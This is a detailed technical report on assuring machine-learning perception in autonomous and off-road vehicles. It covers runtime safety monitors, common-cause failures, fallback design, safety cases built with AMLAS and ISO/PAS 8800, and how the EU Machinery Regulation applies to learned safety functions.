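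Nesti and colleagues built a Simplex system on a small four-wheeled rover that drove through laboratory corridors. A neural network steered, and a separate safety program on the same computer board used only lidar distances. As obstacles came closer, the safety program capped the speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the program triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the caps took effect and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

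The team kept the side safety zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a two-metre-wide corridor. It considered this acceptable because the network normally drives at no more than 1 m/s. The network and the safety program also used the same lidar, so neither could react to an object that the lidar missed.

### When both channels fail together

Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more items from a single shared cause. To find such causes, engineers look for what the items have in common, such as software, location, environment or maintenance staff.

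Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in a million. But if 5% of each channel's failures have a shared cause that disables both, the joint rate is about 0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 20,000 hours, which is 50 times the independent rate. Reducing the failures specific to each channel barely lowers this rate unless the shared failures also become rarer.

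The yard tractor has the same problem. Its camera model is allowed to fail up to 4 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour because the laser scanner misses only one person in a hundred. If 5% of the camera's failures happen in dust that also blinds the scanner, the joint rate is 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, six times the limit of 4 × 10⁻⁷. To meet the limit, the camera model would need a failure rate below 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the failure-free test would grow from 75,000 hours to about 450,000 hours.

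Researchers disagree about how far learned channels share errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that some pairs of sensors make completely uncorrelated errors. In bad weather, for instance, a camera may miss an object while a lidar reports one that does not exist. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured the errors of separately built networks on small images of letters, digits and everyday objects. Even the most different networks had an error correlation close to 0.60. At that correlation, two networks that are each wrong on one image in 1,000 would both be wrong on about six in 10,000, instead of the one in a million expected if their errors were independent. Giving the networks views from different simulated sensors lowered the correlation, but not enough to justify treating them as independent.

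Toy images are a poor basis for estimating the exact correlation between a real camera and a real lidar. The result is still a good reason to require proof from anyone who claims independence, especially since different sensors can share faults unrelated to weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites frozen images, delayed data and calibration errors. A calibration error can make the vehicle locate objects in the wrong place while every sensor still appears to work normally.

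*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that the shared fraction is also hard to measure in normal use because joint failures are rare. By the 3/n rule, showing a joint failure rate below 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 60,000 failure-free hours. A developer can learn more in a week by blowing dust at the vehicle, smearing mud on it, freezing its images and shifting its calibration, then counting how often both channels miss the same dummy.

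### A monitor based on soil mechanics

Off the road, the ground itself can be the hazard. Naik, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs*, built a monitor that checks a planned path for soft soil and steep slopes. It uses Bekker's formula for how far a wheel sinks:

p = (k_c / b + k_φ) zⁿ

Here p is the pressure under the wheel, b is the width of the contact area and z is the depth. The constants k_c, k_φ and n describe the soil and vary with moisture and compaction. The monitor therefore allows for an error of up to 20% in each constant and uses the greatest resulting depth. For loose dune sand, the study's values give a depth of 6.7 centimetres at a fixed pressure of 20 kilopascals under a wheel 20 centimetres wide. The greatest depth within the 20% margin is 12.3 centimetres, almost double.

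When risky ground comes into sensor range, the vehicle slows to 2 m/s and the monitor draws a buffer around the area, wide enough for a turn. If the path crosses the buffer, the planner has to find a new one within

t = (d − (v − v_min)² / (2a)) / v_min − delay

where d is the distance to the buffer and v_min is the slow speed. A vehicle at 5 m/s that is 10 metres from the buffer, brakes at 3 m/s² and has a delay of 0.5 seconds gets 3.75 seconds. If no new path arrives in time, the vehicle halts on the last ground that the monitor found safe.

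The team ran the monitor on ten random simulated maps, each 100 metres square. A violation means the vehicle entered ground beyond the limits.

| Assumed soil uncertainty | Path length | Time | Violations | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 125 m | 25.0 s | 12 | 0 |
| ±10% | 135 m | 30.8 s | 3 | 4 |
| ±20% | 148 m | 39.5 s | 1 | 9 |
| ±25% | 156 m | 45.8 s | 0 | 12 |
| ±30% | 165 m | 52.3 s | 0 | 15 |

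Naik and colleagues prefer a 20% margin as the best balance, although it takes 58% more time. A developer with a safety goal should instead choose the margin based on the tolerable rate of violations. Ten maps are too few for this, because even if none of them had a violation, the true rate could be as high as one map in four.

The simulation also gave the vehicle the true soil type within sensor range and an exact height map. A real vehicle has to infer both, and may mistake a crust over mud for firm ground. The halt is barely tested. It never occurred in the random trials, so the team had to set up a case to demonstrate it.

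### An alarm learned from human interventions

A formula for soft soil does not cover a bank that tips the robot sideways or a bush that blocks it. Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, trained an alarm on the moments when people took control of an off-road robot. Logs of these interventions contain hardly any failures, because the person steps in first. The interventions also come late, since people usually watch a situation develop before they act. Three annotators therefore reviewed the video of each one and marked the first moment when continuing would lead the robot into the hazard.

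Twice a second, the network scores the risk that such a moment will come within four seconds, based on the ground along the planned path, speed and curvature. It was trained on 163 interventions and 329 minutes of normal driving at six sites. It was tested on 142 events and 205 minutes of normal driving at five other sites. The robot drove itself at two of those five sites, and a person steered it remotely at the other three.

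A cumulative-sum rule (CUSUM) turns the scores into alarms:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is how far the current score lies above its level in normal driving, in units of its usual spread, and k is 3. Values of z_t above 3 increase C, and values below 3 reduce it, though never below zero. The alarm sounds when C reaches a threshold h. With h = 6, a single isolated value of 8 raises C to 5, and two normal images with a value of 0 bring it back to zero. Four values of 4.5 in a row raise C to 1.5, 3, 4.5 and then 6, which triggers the alarm. A threshold applied to each image separately would miss the 4.5s if it were set high enough to avoid an alarm at 8.

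With a target of ten false alarms an hour, the alarm caught 85 of the 142 events. The best of nine other methods, which the team had adapted to the task, caught 26. The same network caught 53 with a rule that used single images, and 34 when the team trained it on the moment of intervention instead of an earlier moment. Both the earlier labels and the summing across images therefore contributed to the gain.

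The alarm still missed 57 events, or 40%. In 64 cases it sounded more than two seconds before the person took over, so a fallback that needs two seconds would have been in time for 45% of events. Kang and Seo report that raising the false-alarm limit further added few detections. The robot's low camera cannot see a ditch behind a crest, and some hazards were probably rare in the training data. The alarm only warns, so a person or the navigation software has to slow the robot or re-plan.

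Actual false-alarm rates ranged from 7.3 to 12.9 an hour and exceeded the target of ten at two of the five sites. The team set each site's threshold from two minutes of normal driving, in which a robot at the target rate would average only a third of a false alarm. A longer drive would set the threshold more reliably. Ten false alarms an hour may suit a research robot with a person nearby, but a farm robot that stopped at every false alarm would stop 80 times in an eight-hour shift.

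The two monitors would complement each other. The soil monitor has limits that an engineer can check by hand, but it covers only sinking and slopes. The learned alarm covers more kinds of danger, but without a guarantee for any of them.

### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these systems fall back to stopping the vehicle, which is the right default in a depot but not everywhere. Neither off-road study tests a fallback for places where the vehicle must keep moving.

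A train may hit a vehicle that stops on a level crossing. A tractor and trailer 18 metres long need to travel 26 metres to clear a crossing 8 metres wide. That takes 5.2 seconds at 5 m/s, but 13 seconds if a monitor has cut the speed to 2 m/s. The vehicle should therefore complete its checks while it can still stop short of the tracks, and enter only if there is room on the far side. Once on the crossing, it should no longer stop for an alarm about an unfamiliar image, but it should still stop for a person directly ahead.

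On a mine haul road, a vehicle that stops in its lane can be hit from behind. Suppose dust limits the view to 30 metres and a loaded truck follows at 10 m/s. If its driver takes one second to react and the truck brakes at 1.5 m/s² downhill, it needs 43 metres to stop and hits the stationary vehicle at 6.3 m/s. A better fallback is to continue slowly to a marked pull-off while warning other vehicles by radio. The mine has to provide enough pull-offs for this, so their spacing is part of the safety requirements.

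A military carrier that stops under fire becomes an easy target and may block the vehicles behind it. If it always stops for unfamiliar objects, an enemy can halt it by putting one in its path. But if it drives on despite an alarm, it may run over a wounded soldier. The force that uses the vehicle, not its engineers, has to settle this trade-off by deciding beforehand which alarms may stop the vehicle and who may change that setting.

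All three cases need a fallback that keeps the vehicle driving, and driving requires perception, perhaps from the model that the monitor has just rejected. The developer has to provide a reduced driving mode that works without that model, such as following a stored route at low speed and using the laser scanner to detect obstacles. This mode needs its own requirements and tests. It also needs a time limit, because the vehicle's estimate of its position gets worse as it drives.

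### What a remote operator can supply

Remote operators are good at judgements that can wait until the vehicle has stopped in a safe place. An operator can then tell a tarpaulin from a person lying down, choose a way round a fallen tree, or phone someone on site. Nesti and colleagues, for example, had a person approve the restart after a stop.

Remote operators are much less useful against a sudden danger. Kang and Seo cite a road-design value of 2.5 seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard. If the link adds half a second, a vehicle at 5 m/s travels 15 metres before it starts to brake and another 4.2 before it stops. An operator responsible for several vehicles may also be watching a different one when the alarm sounds. A developer should therefore not rely on an operator to prevent a collision that is only seconds away.

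An operator who looks at the same camera image as the model is not an independent check, since mud on the lens, for instance, hides a person from both. The link to the operator can also drop out, for example behind a hill. The vehicle has to detect this by itself and choose a fallback that suits the place, because anyone with a jammer can halt a vehicle that always stops when the link fails.

The operator's limited attention also restricts how many false alarms are acceptable. If one person supervises ten tractors and each raises 3.6 false alarms an hour, the operator receives one every 100 seconds. If each alarm takes two minutes to handle, an hour's alarms require 72 minutes of work. To keep false alarms to a quarter of the operator's time, each tractor may raise at most 0.75 an hour, or about 0.002% of images at ten images a second.

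## Turning requirements into a safety argument

Once a developer has a tolerable accident rate, limits on the detector, data, planner and monitor, and test reports, someone still has to judge whether these justify letting the vehicle drive. A safety case sets out the reasons in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

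### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the yard tractor's camera model fails to detect a person at most 4 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour in this depot". Evidence is a record, such as a log of 75,000 hours without a failure. The argument is the reasoning for why the record supports the claim.

The log alone does not show that the test hours resembled later use, that the testers would have noticed a failure, that the tractor still runs the same version of the model, or that 4 × 10⁻⁵ is the right limit. That limit depends on a laser scanner stopping the tractor for 99 people out of 100, so the safety case also needs claims that the scanner does this and that dust does not blind both sensors at once. If any of these claims is false, the tractor may be unsafe despite a perfect test result.

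Engineers usually draw the safety case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), goals are the claims, strategies show how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and solutions are the evidence. Separate boxes hold the context and assumptions, so a reader can see that a claim about one depot does not cover another.

The other common notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021), written at the consultancy Adelard for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, uses CAE and adds "side claims", which justify each step from smaller claims to a larger one. It also separates what a test report appears to show from whether the report is trustworthy.

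### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case alongside a machine learning model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Each stage provides a GSN diagram with blanks, which the team fills in to produce one part of the argument.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Doubt it answers |
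|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the vehicle, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component | Do the requirements address this vehicle's hazards, in this place? |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable limits on performance and robustness; results of checking them | Would a model within these limits be safe enough? |
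| 3. Data | The measurable limits | Justified data requirements; data for development, internal tests and verification; a log and validation results | Can these data teach and test what the limits demand? |
| 4. Learning | The limits; development and internal test data | A chosen model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | Are there good reasons for choosing this model and this way of training it? |
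| 5. Verification | The chosen model; the limits; verification data | Test results and any formal proofs; a justification of the data | Does the model meet the limits on inputs its developers never used? |
| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the vehicle and surroundings; the computer's specification | A log of assumptions; a check of the platform; integration test results | Does the model still meet the limits in the vehicle, and will it later? |

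The last stage can matter even when nobody retrains the model. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the vehicle's small computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the network's weights less precisely, so the team has to repeat its verification on that computer.

Verification data should contain a higher proportion of difficult cases than ordinary driving does, so the team has to weight the results by the operational profile to estimate the failure rate in use.

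AMLAS also assumes that the wider safety process has identified the right requirements. If it has not, the vehicle can still be dangerous even when all six stages go well. Uber's design did not consider jaywalkers, so a safety case for its detector alone could have looked complete without mentioning them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* therefore tells developers not to use the method in isolation from system-level standards.

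Teams have applied AMLAS to software that recommends sepsis treatment, a wildfire alert system and the SMIRK emergency brake. These projects show that people can follow the method, but not that it makes systems safer. AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled examples, so a planner trained with reinforcement learning would need an adapted version. Chen and colleagues criticise its focus on development and its lack of automated tools. Paterson and colleagues include monitoring in the deployment stage but still list it as an open question, along with precise metrics and the justification of data requirements.

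### From missed stop signs to 95% of frames

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, worked through a similar process for BSI, the British standards body. His example is a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs, and it illustrates ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles. The derivation has four steps:

1. A safety analysis sets the tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles.
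2. The number of stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles turns this into a tolerable probability of missing any one sign.
3. The camera's frame rate and the car's decision software determine in how many frames the model must detect the sign.
4. The car's top speed and worst braking determine how far away it must do so.

Hawkins therefore requires the model to detect stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

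He gives no figures for the first three steps, so nobody can recalculate the 95%. If one missed sign per 1,000 miles is tolerable and the car passes 500 signs in that distance, it may miss 0.2% of them. A model that never detects 5% of signs but always detects the rest would meet the 95% requirement and miss 25 signs per 1,000 miles.

The requirement also counts frames that come too late to help. If a test car waits for a minute in a queue near a stop sign, a camera running at ten frames a second records 600 easy frames. The model could miss the sign in all 30 frames of the approach and still score over 95%. A better requirement would set a maximum probability of missing a sign entirely, and count only detections made while the car can still stop.

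#### The false-detection requirement

When there is no stop sign on the planned path, Hawkins requires that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the model must correctly report no sign with a probability above 99%, which allows false signs in fewer than 1% of frames. It could also mean that the probability of a false sign must not exceed 99%, in which case a model that reported false stop signs in 98% of frames would pass.

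Paterson and colleagues use the same example and require a probability below 1% in each frame, so the first reading is almost certainly the intended one. But at ten frames a second, even 1% would allow 360 false detections an hour. A clearer version would be:

> Where no stop sign exists on the planned path within 80 metres, the ML component shall report a stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames. It shall not report a false sign in N or more consecutive frames more than R times per 1,000 miles.

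N is the number of frames that would make the car brake, and R is the tolerable number of needless stops. The developer has to derive both for the particular vehicle.

#### One score for three requirements

Hawkins next combines the three requirements into a single target for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A model can meet this target without reaching the required 95% detection rate. For example, a detector that finds 90% of signs with no false alarms scores 0.90 but misses twice as many signs as the first requirement allows. Hawkins tells developers to justify the threshold against all three requirements, and 0.90 would fail that check because it would accept this detector. The developer should keep a separate limit for each requirement.

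#### The data, design and verification records

The data requirements use the four properties that Gauerhof and colleagues used: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, recorded in Germany, for a car that will drive in the UK. The team removes signs that do not apply in the UK, but this does not add the British signs that German roads lack.

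The team must also collect samples for every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The listed levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If all were viable, each combination would have an average of 0.7 images per type of sign. The team in the example uses synthetic images to make up for a shortage of images with heavy rain, but the example doesn't include a count of images by combination.

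The design log records each choice and the reason for it. The team starts with a network from an autonomous truck because it considers the driving scenes similar enough. It then trains many candidates and picks the one with the best balance between misses and false alarms. A reviewer can use the log to ask whether a network first used in a truck suits a car, or whether the team properly weighed the risk of missing a sign against that of stopping needlessly.

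People outside the development team assemble the verification images, which include difficult combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model's score stays at 0.90 up to a level of 0.5 on a scale of artificial haze. To use this result in a safety case, the team needs to know how many metres of visibility 0.5 represents and how well people see signs in such fog, because the stated aim is to match a competent human driver. The example gives neither, and Paterson and colleagues present a similar graph only as an illustration.

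### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to each project

Under ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), developers must trace every requirement on the AI system to its source, analyse their data sets for weaknesses and give each test a pass criterion. If the model meets its requirements for only some inputs, the developers must tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle.

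The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 states that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument. The document has sections on quantitative targets and on designing thresholds, but the developer must choose and defend the numbers, so a buyer who knows only that a supplier followed the document doesn't know how many people the model fails to detect.

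It also does not cover hazard analysis, for which developers use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Like those standards, it covers only series-production road vehicles, so developers of off-road vehicles can borrow its methods but need another source for their hazards and risk targets.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, also relies on a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of a standard that sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. Pavlitska (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compares which neural network weaknesses the standards cover, and lists explainability under UL 4600 but not under ISO/PAS 8800. Some reviewers interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) based a checklist on UL 4600. This helps them find missing topics, but a safety case that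 covers every topic can still contain a weak argument.

#### How companies use it

Little evidence exists so far on how companies apply ISO/PAS 8800. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, interviewed 12 people from industry and research, then asked six people to assess the guidance developed in the study. Some individuals knew the specification, but their organisations did not formally apply it, partly because it is voluntary and likely to change.

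The interviewees also described problems with safety standards in general. Some teams wrote software before doing the hazard analysis, and others took shortcuts. One participant said producing a safety case for each of thousands of software updates made no sense. The study is a master's thesis with a small sample, and two thirds of the first group worked in Sweden, so it cannot show how common these practices are.

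Most published applications of ISO/PAS 8800 are worked examples. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the standard to a model that estimates a battery's charge, a simpler task than recognising people. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* finds the standard's measures incomplete for language models in vehicles. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists an international project on the subject that began in June 2026, so more practical guidance may follow.

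### Looking for reasons the argument might fail

A defeater is a stated reason why an argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recording in which the yard tractor's camera model misses a worker. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, for example because all the test hours were in dry weather.

Bloomfield and colleagues built their templates around defeaters, some of which they collected at two workshops with defence staff and outside experts. One vehicle they considered was an autonomous carrier that moves equipment over roads and grass, but not through marshes or minefields. The first two columns of this table paraphrase part of their list of defeaters for a learned sensor, and the third applies it to such a carrier.

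| Defeater | Proposed answer | Example on a carrier |
|---|---|---|
| The trials leave out critical situations | Inject faults based on known incidents; look for difficult cases | No trial included a soldier lying in long grass |
| The trials or simulations are not realistic enough | Use several kinds of simulation and more focused trials | Simulated wet grass gives too much grip |
| The metrics do not measure safety | Justify the link between metric and hazard | A good average recall hides missed casualties |
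| The data no longer match the surroundings | Keep collecting and checking data | The model trained in summer and now works in snow |
| The metrics are hard to combine | Further research | Recall per image does not convert into collisions per hour |

The paper also gives examples, which it calls speculative, of claims that existing evidence might support. In one, a tracker followed 41% of pedestrians over 20 frames and lost 19%, and the claim is that the system identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least a second. This seems to count the remaining 40%, who were neither followed nor lost, as identified, which is itself an undercutting defeater.

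In another example, test drivers took control of a car 110 times in 1.4 million miles. The claim is that the car will crash at most 89 times per million miles, with 95% confidence. Although the evidence supports this claim if every takeover counts as a crash, the claim is far too weak to justify putting the vehicle into service, because conventional cars in the US crash only about twice per million miles.

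A team can answer a defeater by providing new evidence or by narrowing the claim, for instance to driving in daylight. If neither is enough, the defeater should stay in the safety case as an open doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues show this for a software update, where ordinary tests settle the doubts about conventional code but may not settle those about a retrained model.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found in *Defeater Cards* that teams describe defeaters inconsistently and have no standard way to document them. The researchers propose a structured record for each defeater and tried it in two case studies. But the number of defeaters is a poor measure of quality. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* warns that teams can rewrite ordinary claims as defeaters and then answer them, which may create false confidence.

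### Confirmation bias

Critics argue that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Its safety case missed the key dangers, and the investigator, Haddon-Cave, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report blamed the use of safety cases for a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

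The safety researcher Nancy Leveson is the most prominent critic. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on the System Safety Mailing List, one participant summarised her concern that a regulator who reads a safety case may adopt its writers' way of thinking instead of challenging it. Peter Ladkin replied by asking why people who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from the same bias, but he offered no evidence that they don't. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further than Leveson and cites research suggesting that a case free of the bias may be impossible to produce.

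Supporters of safety cases reply that reviewers should try to defeat these cases. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends asking how strongly each piece of evidence supports the opposite claim. Suppose the yard tractor's camera model runs for 1,000 hours without a failure. A model that fails at exactly the limit of 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour has a 96% chance of doing this, but one that fails ten times as often still has a 67% chance. The result does little to distinguish an acceptable model from a dangerous one, which a team that looked only for supporting evidence could easily miss.

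An independent review of a safety case takes considerable work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of a case about an AI model, but the method would transfer to vehicles. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first noted their concerns separately, then checked the logic together and developed the three strongest arguments against the case.

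Reviewers may also lack the knowledge they need. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that they often have to extract the argument from the documents, and that its authors may assume reviewers know the system as well as its developers do. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) adds that an unsystematic search for defeaters can itself suffer from confirmation bias.

There is little evidence that either the cases or the reviews prevent accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the concern about confirmation bias credible, although Habli and Hawkins helped to create AMLAS. They also point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost. Some researchers propose calculating a confidence score for the argument, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA, 2016)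 found little evidence that such scores are trustworthy. It noted that the techniques' inventors usually offer only a plausible example as evidence.

Independent challenge still seems worthwhile, because an outsider can easily find some errors once the argument is written down. For example, SMIRK's published safety case gives two different limits for runs of missed images. Researchers could test the benefit by planting flaws in several safety cases and counting how many each kind of review finds.

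### Reopening the case

A safety case predicts how the vehicle will behave in use, so field data can prove it wrong before anyone is hurt. The developer should decide in advance which findings will reopen which part. With the AMLAS stages, the rules might be:

| Finding in the field | Stage to reopen |
|---|---|
| A near miss of a kind that the hazard analysis does not include | 1. Scoping |
| A near miss although the model stayed within its limits | 2. Requirements |
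| People or conditions that are more common than the data assumed | 3. Data |
| More missed detections than the tests predicted | 5. Verification |
| A new camera, computer or software library | 6. Deployment |

Reopening one stage usually means rechecking the later ones. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a prostate cancer diagnosis tool that, in use, sometimes identified cancer correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included this error, so the team had to return to the first stage.

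The earlier estimate for the yard tractor assumed that people crouching at dusk make up 1% of encounters, and gave an overall failure probability of 0.38%. Suppose the tractor's records show ten such people in the first 200 encounters, where the developer expected two. If the 1% figure were right and encounters were independent, the chance of seeing ten or more would be below one in 10,000. If the true share is 5%, and the share of people standing in daylight is lower by the same amount, the failure probability rises to about 1.2%. The safety case then no longer supports the original claim, even though no accident has happened and the model has not changed. The developer could restrict the tractor to daylight while collecting more data.

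ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and reapproving a retrained model. Rewriting the whole argument for every software update would be impractical, as one participant in the study by Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld pointed out. The developer can instead link each claim to the software and data it depends on, then recheck only the claims that an update affects. For a retrained model, these will include most claims about perception.

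Bloomfield and colleagues suggest releasing changes to a few vehicles first, because the full effect of a change to a learned component is hard to predict. The developer then has to show that vehicles running the old and new versions can work safely together. Delaying an update is also risky if the old version contains a known flaw, so the safety case should compare the risks of releasing the update and delaying it.

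An unmanned vehicle has no driver aboard to report that it nearly hit someone, so it should record every emergency stop, monitor alarm and remote intervention, with the sensor data from several seconds before. These records will omit people whom neither the model nor the monitor noticed, so the developer also needs to check random samples of ordinary driving against an independent source, such as fixed cameras in the depot. In a field or on a military route without fixed cameras, staff could place dummies along the way and check which ones the vehicle detected.

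## What law and defence guidance demand before deployment

In Europe, the body that must accept a safety case depends on the vehicle. The same pedestrian detector would go to an independent testing organisation if it stops a driverless yard tractor, to a vehicle approval authority if it stops a car, and to the armed forces themselves if it stops a military carrier. These bodies' rules describe outcomes to achieve or a process to follow, but none of them limits how many people the detector may miss.

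### Which vehicles count as machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers powered machines with moving parts, including yard tractors, mine trucks and many field robots. It excludes cars and lorries that fall under EU vehicle approval, and machines specially designed for the military or the police.

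Farm and forestry tractors with their own approval rules are also outside it, but machinery mounted on them is covered. A driverless tractor and the weeding machine it carries can therefore fall under different laws. A machine that also drives on public roads may need further approval under Regulation (EU) 2025/14. The detailed rules for that approval were still in first draft in April 2026, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

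### Which learned functions need a notified body

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves and declare that they comply. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, describes third-party assessment as compulsory for six categories, listed in Part A of the regulation's Annex I. A notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised by an EU member state, must carry out this assessment.

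Two of the six categories cover systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Point 5 applies when a manufacturer sells such a system separately as a safety component. Point 6 applies when the system is built into a machine, and the notified body then has to assess only that system.

The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A camera model that stops a yard tractor for people fits this definition, but a model that picks the quickest route does not. Learned steering is harder to classify because a bad manoeuvre can kill someone, yet steering is part of the tractor's ordinary work rather than a protective measure.

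If a conventionally programmed laser scanner provides all the protection that the safety case relies on, the manufacturer may not need a notified body for the learned parts. Scanners that detect people are in Part B of the same annex, where manufacturers can assess their own products if they fully apply harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law). This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to keep machine learning out of the last safeguard, as Salay and Czarnecki recommended on technical grounds. The yard tractor from earlier sections would not qualify, because its camera model helps to ensure the safety function. The scanner misses one person in a hundred, and the tractor meets its target only because the camera model rarely fails.

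Under the regulation, a category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one of four further conditions. These include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risk of new technologies, both of which describe learned detectors well. The Commission can move a category to Part B, so better standards could eventually let manufacturers certify their own detectors.

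### Models frozen after training

For most detectors, developers train the network, fix its weights and then install the same version in every vehicle. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether a model with fixed weights needs assessment by a notified body.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does. On this reading, the risk comes from behaviour the network acquired in training, whether or not training continues. Intertek sells assurance services for AI, so the broad reading would bring it business. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) takes the opposite view in a presentation to industry and excludes systems that are already fully trained.

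The text partly supports both readings. Manufacturers must consider hazards that could arise from "an intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour after sale, which suggests a machine that keeps changing. But the regulation also prohibits a machine from changing its own settings or rules, including in a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. Few manufacturers could show that a pedestrian detector meets this condition while it retrains itself in service. The narrow reading would therefore leave the two categories almost empty. It would also exempt models whose risks are just as hard to assess as those of models that keep learning. The broad reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, but a court could decide otherwise.

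The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the regulation. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) described a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. In its article *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated in November 2026, the compliance software company IBF Solutions reports that four other chapters had come out by then. The drafting group had still not fully approved the text on AI safety functions, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished.

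Four industry associations had asked for a delay of at least 24 months for the two machine-learning categories, partly because nobody had settled what those categories mean. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that the European Trade Union Confederation opposed the delay, arguing that assessment by a notified body is crucial for machines that use AI as a safety function. The associations dropped the request in early 2026 without giving a reason.

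Until a court or the guide settles whether frozen models are covered, it is safer to assume that they are and that they need assessment by a notified body. The manufacturer may pay for an assessment it did not need, but it avoids the risk of having to withdraw vehicles from the market for lack of one.

### What the notified body checks

Annex III of the regulation contains the health and safety requirements. It starts with a risk assessment by the manufacturer, who must eliminate hazards or, where that is impossible, minimise the risks. Several of the requirements that follow matter especially for a driverless machine:

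- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- The failure of a wireless control link must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The machine must protect safety-critical software against corruption and collect evidence of any changes to it.
- The control system must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year.

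The requirements on movement space, correction and recorded decisions apply only to machines with self-evolving behaviour "or logic" that work with some autonomy. The dispute over frozen models therefore affects these requirements too.

The requirement on wireless links does not oblige the machine to stop when the link fails. Stopping on a level crossing could itself be a hazardous situation, so the manufacturer has to choose a fallback for each place where the link might fail.

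One year of records from one vehicle will reveal little about rare failures. If the yard tractor's camera model fails at its limit of 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a tractor running nonstop will average about 0.35 failures a year, and there is a 70% chance that its records contain none. The regulation requires these records only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance to an authority that asks. An operator who wants to learn from near misses should negotiate data access in the purchase contract and pool the data with data from other sites.

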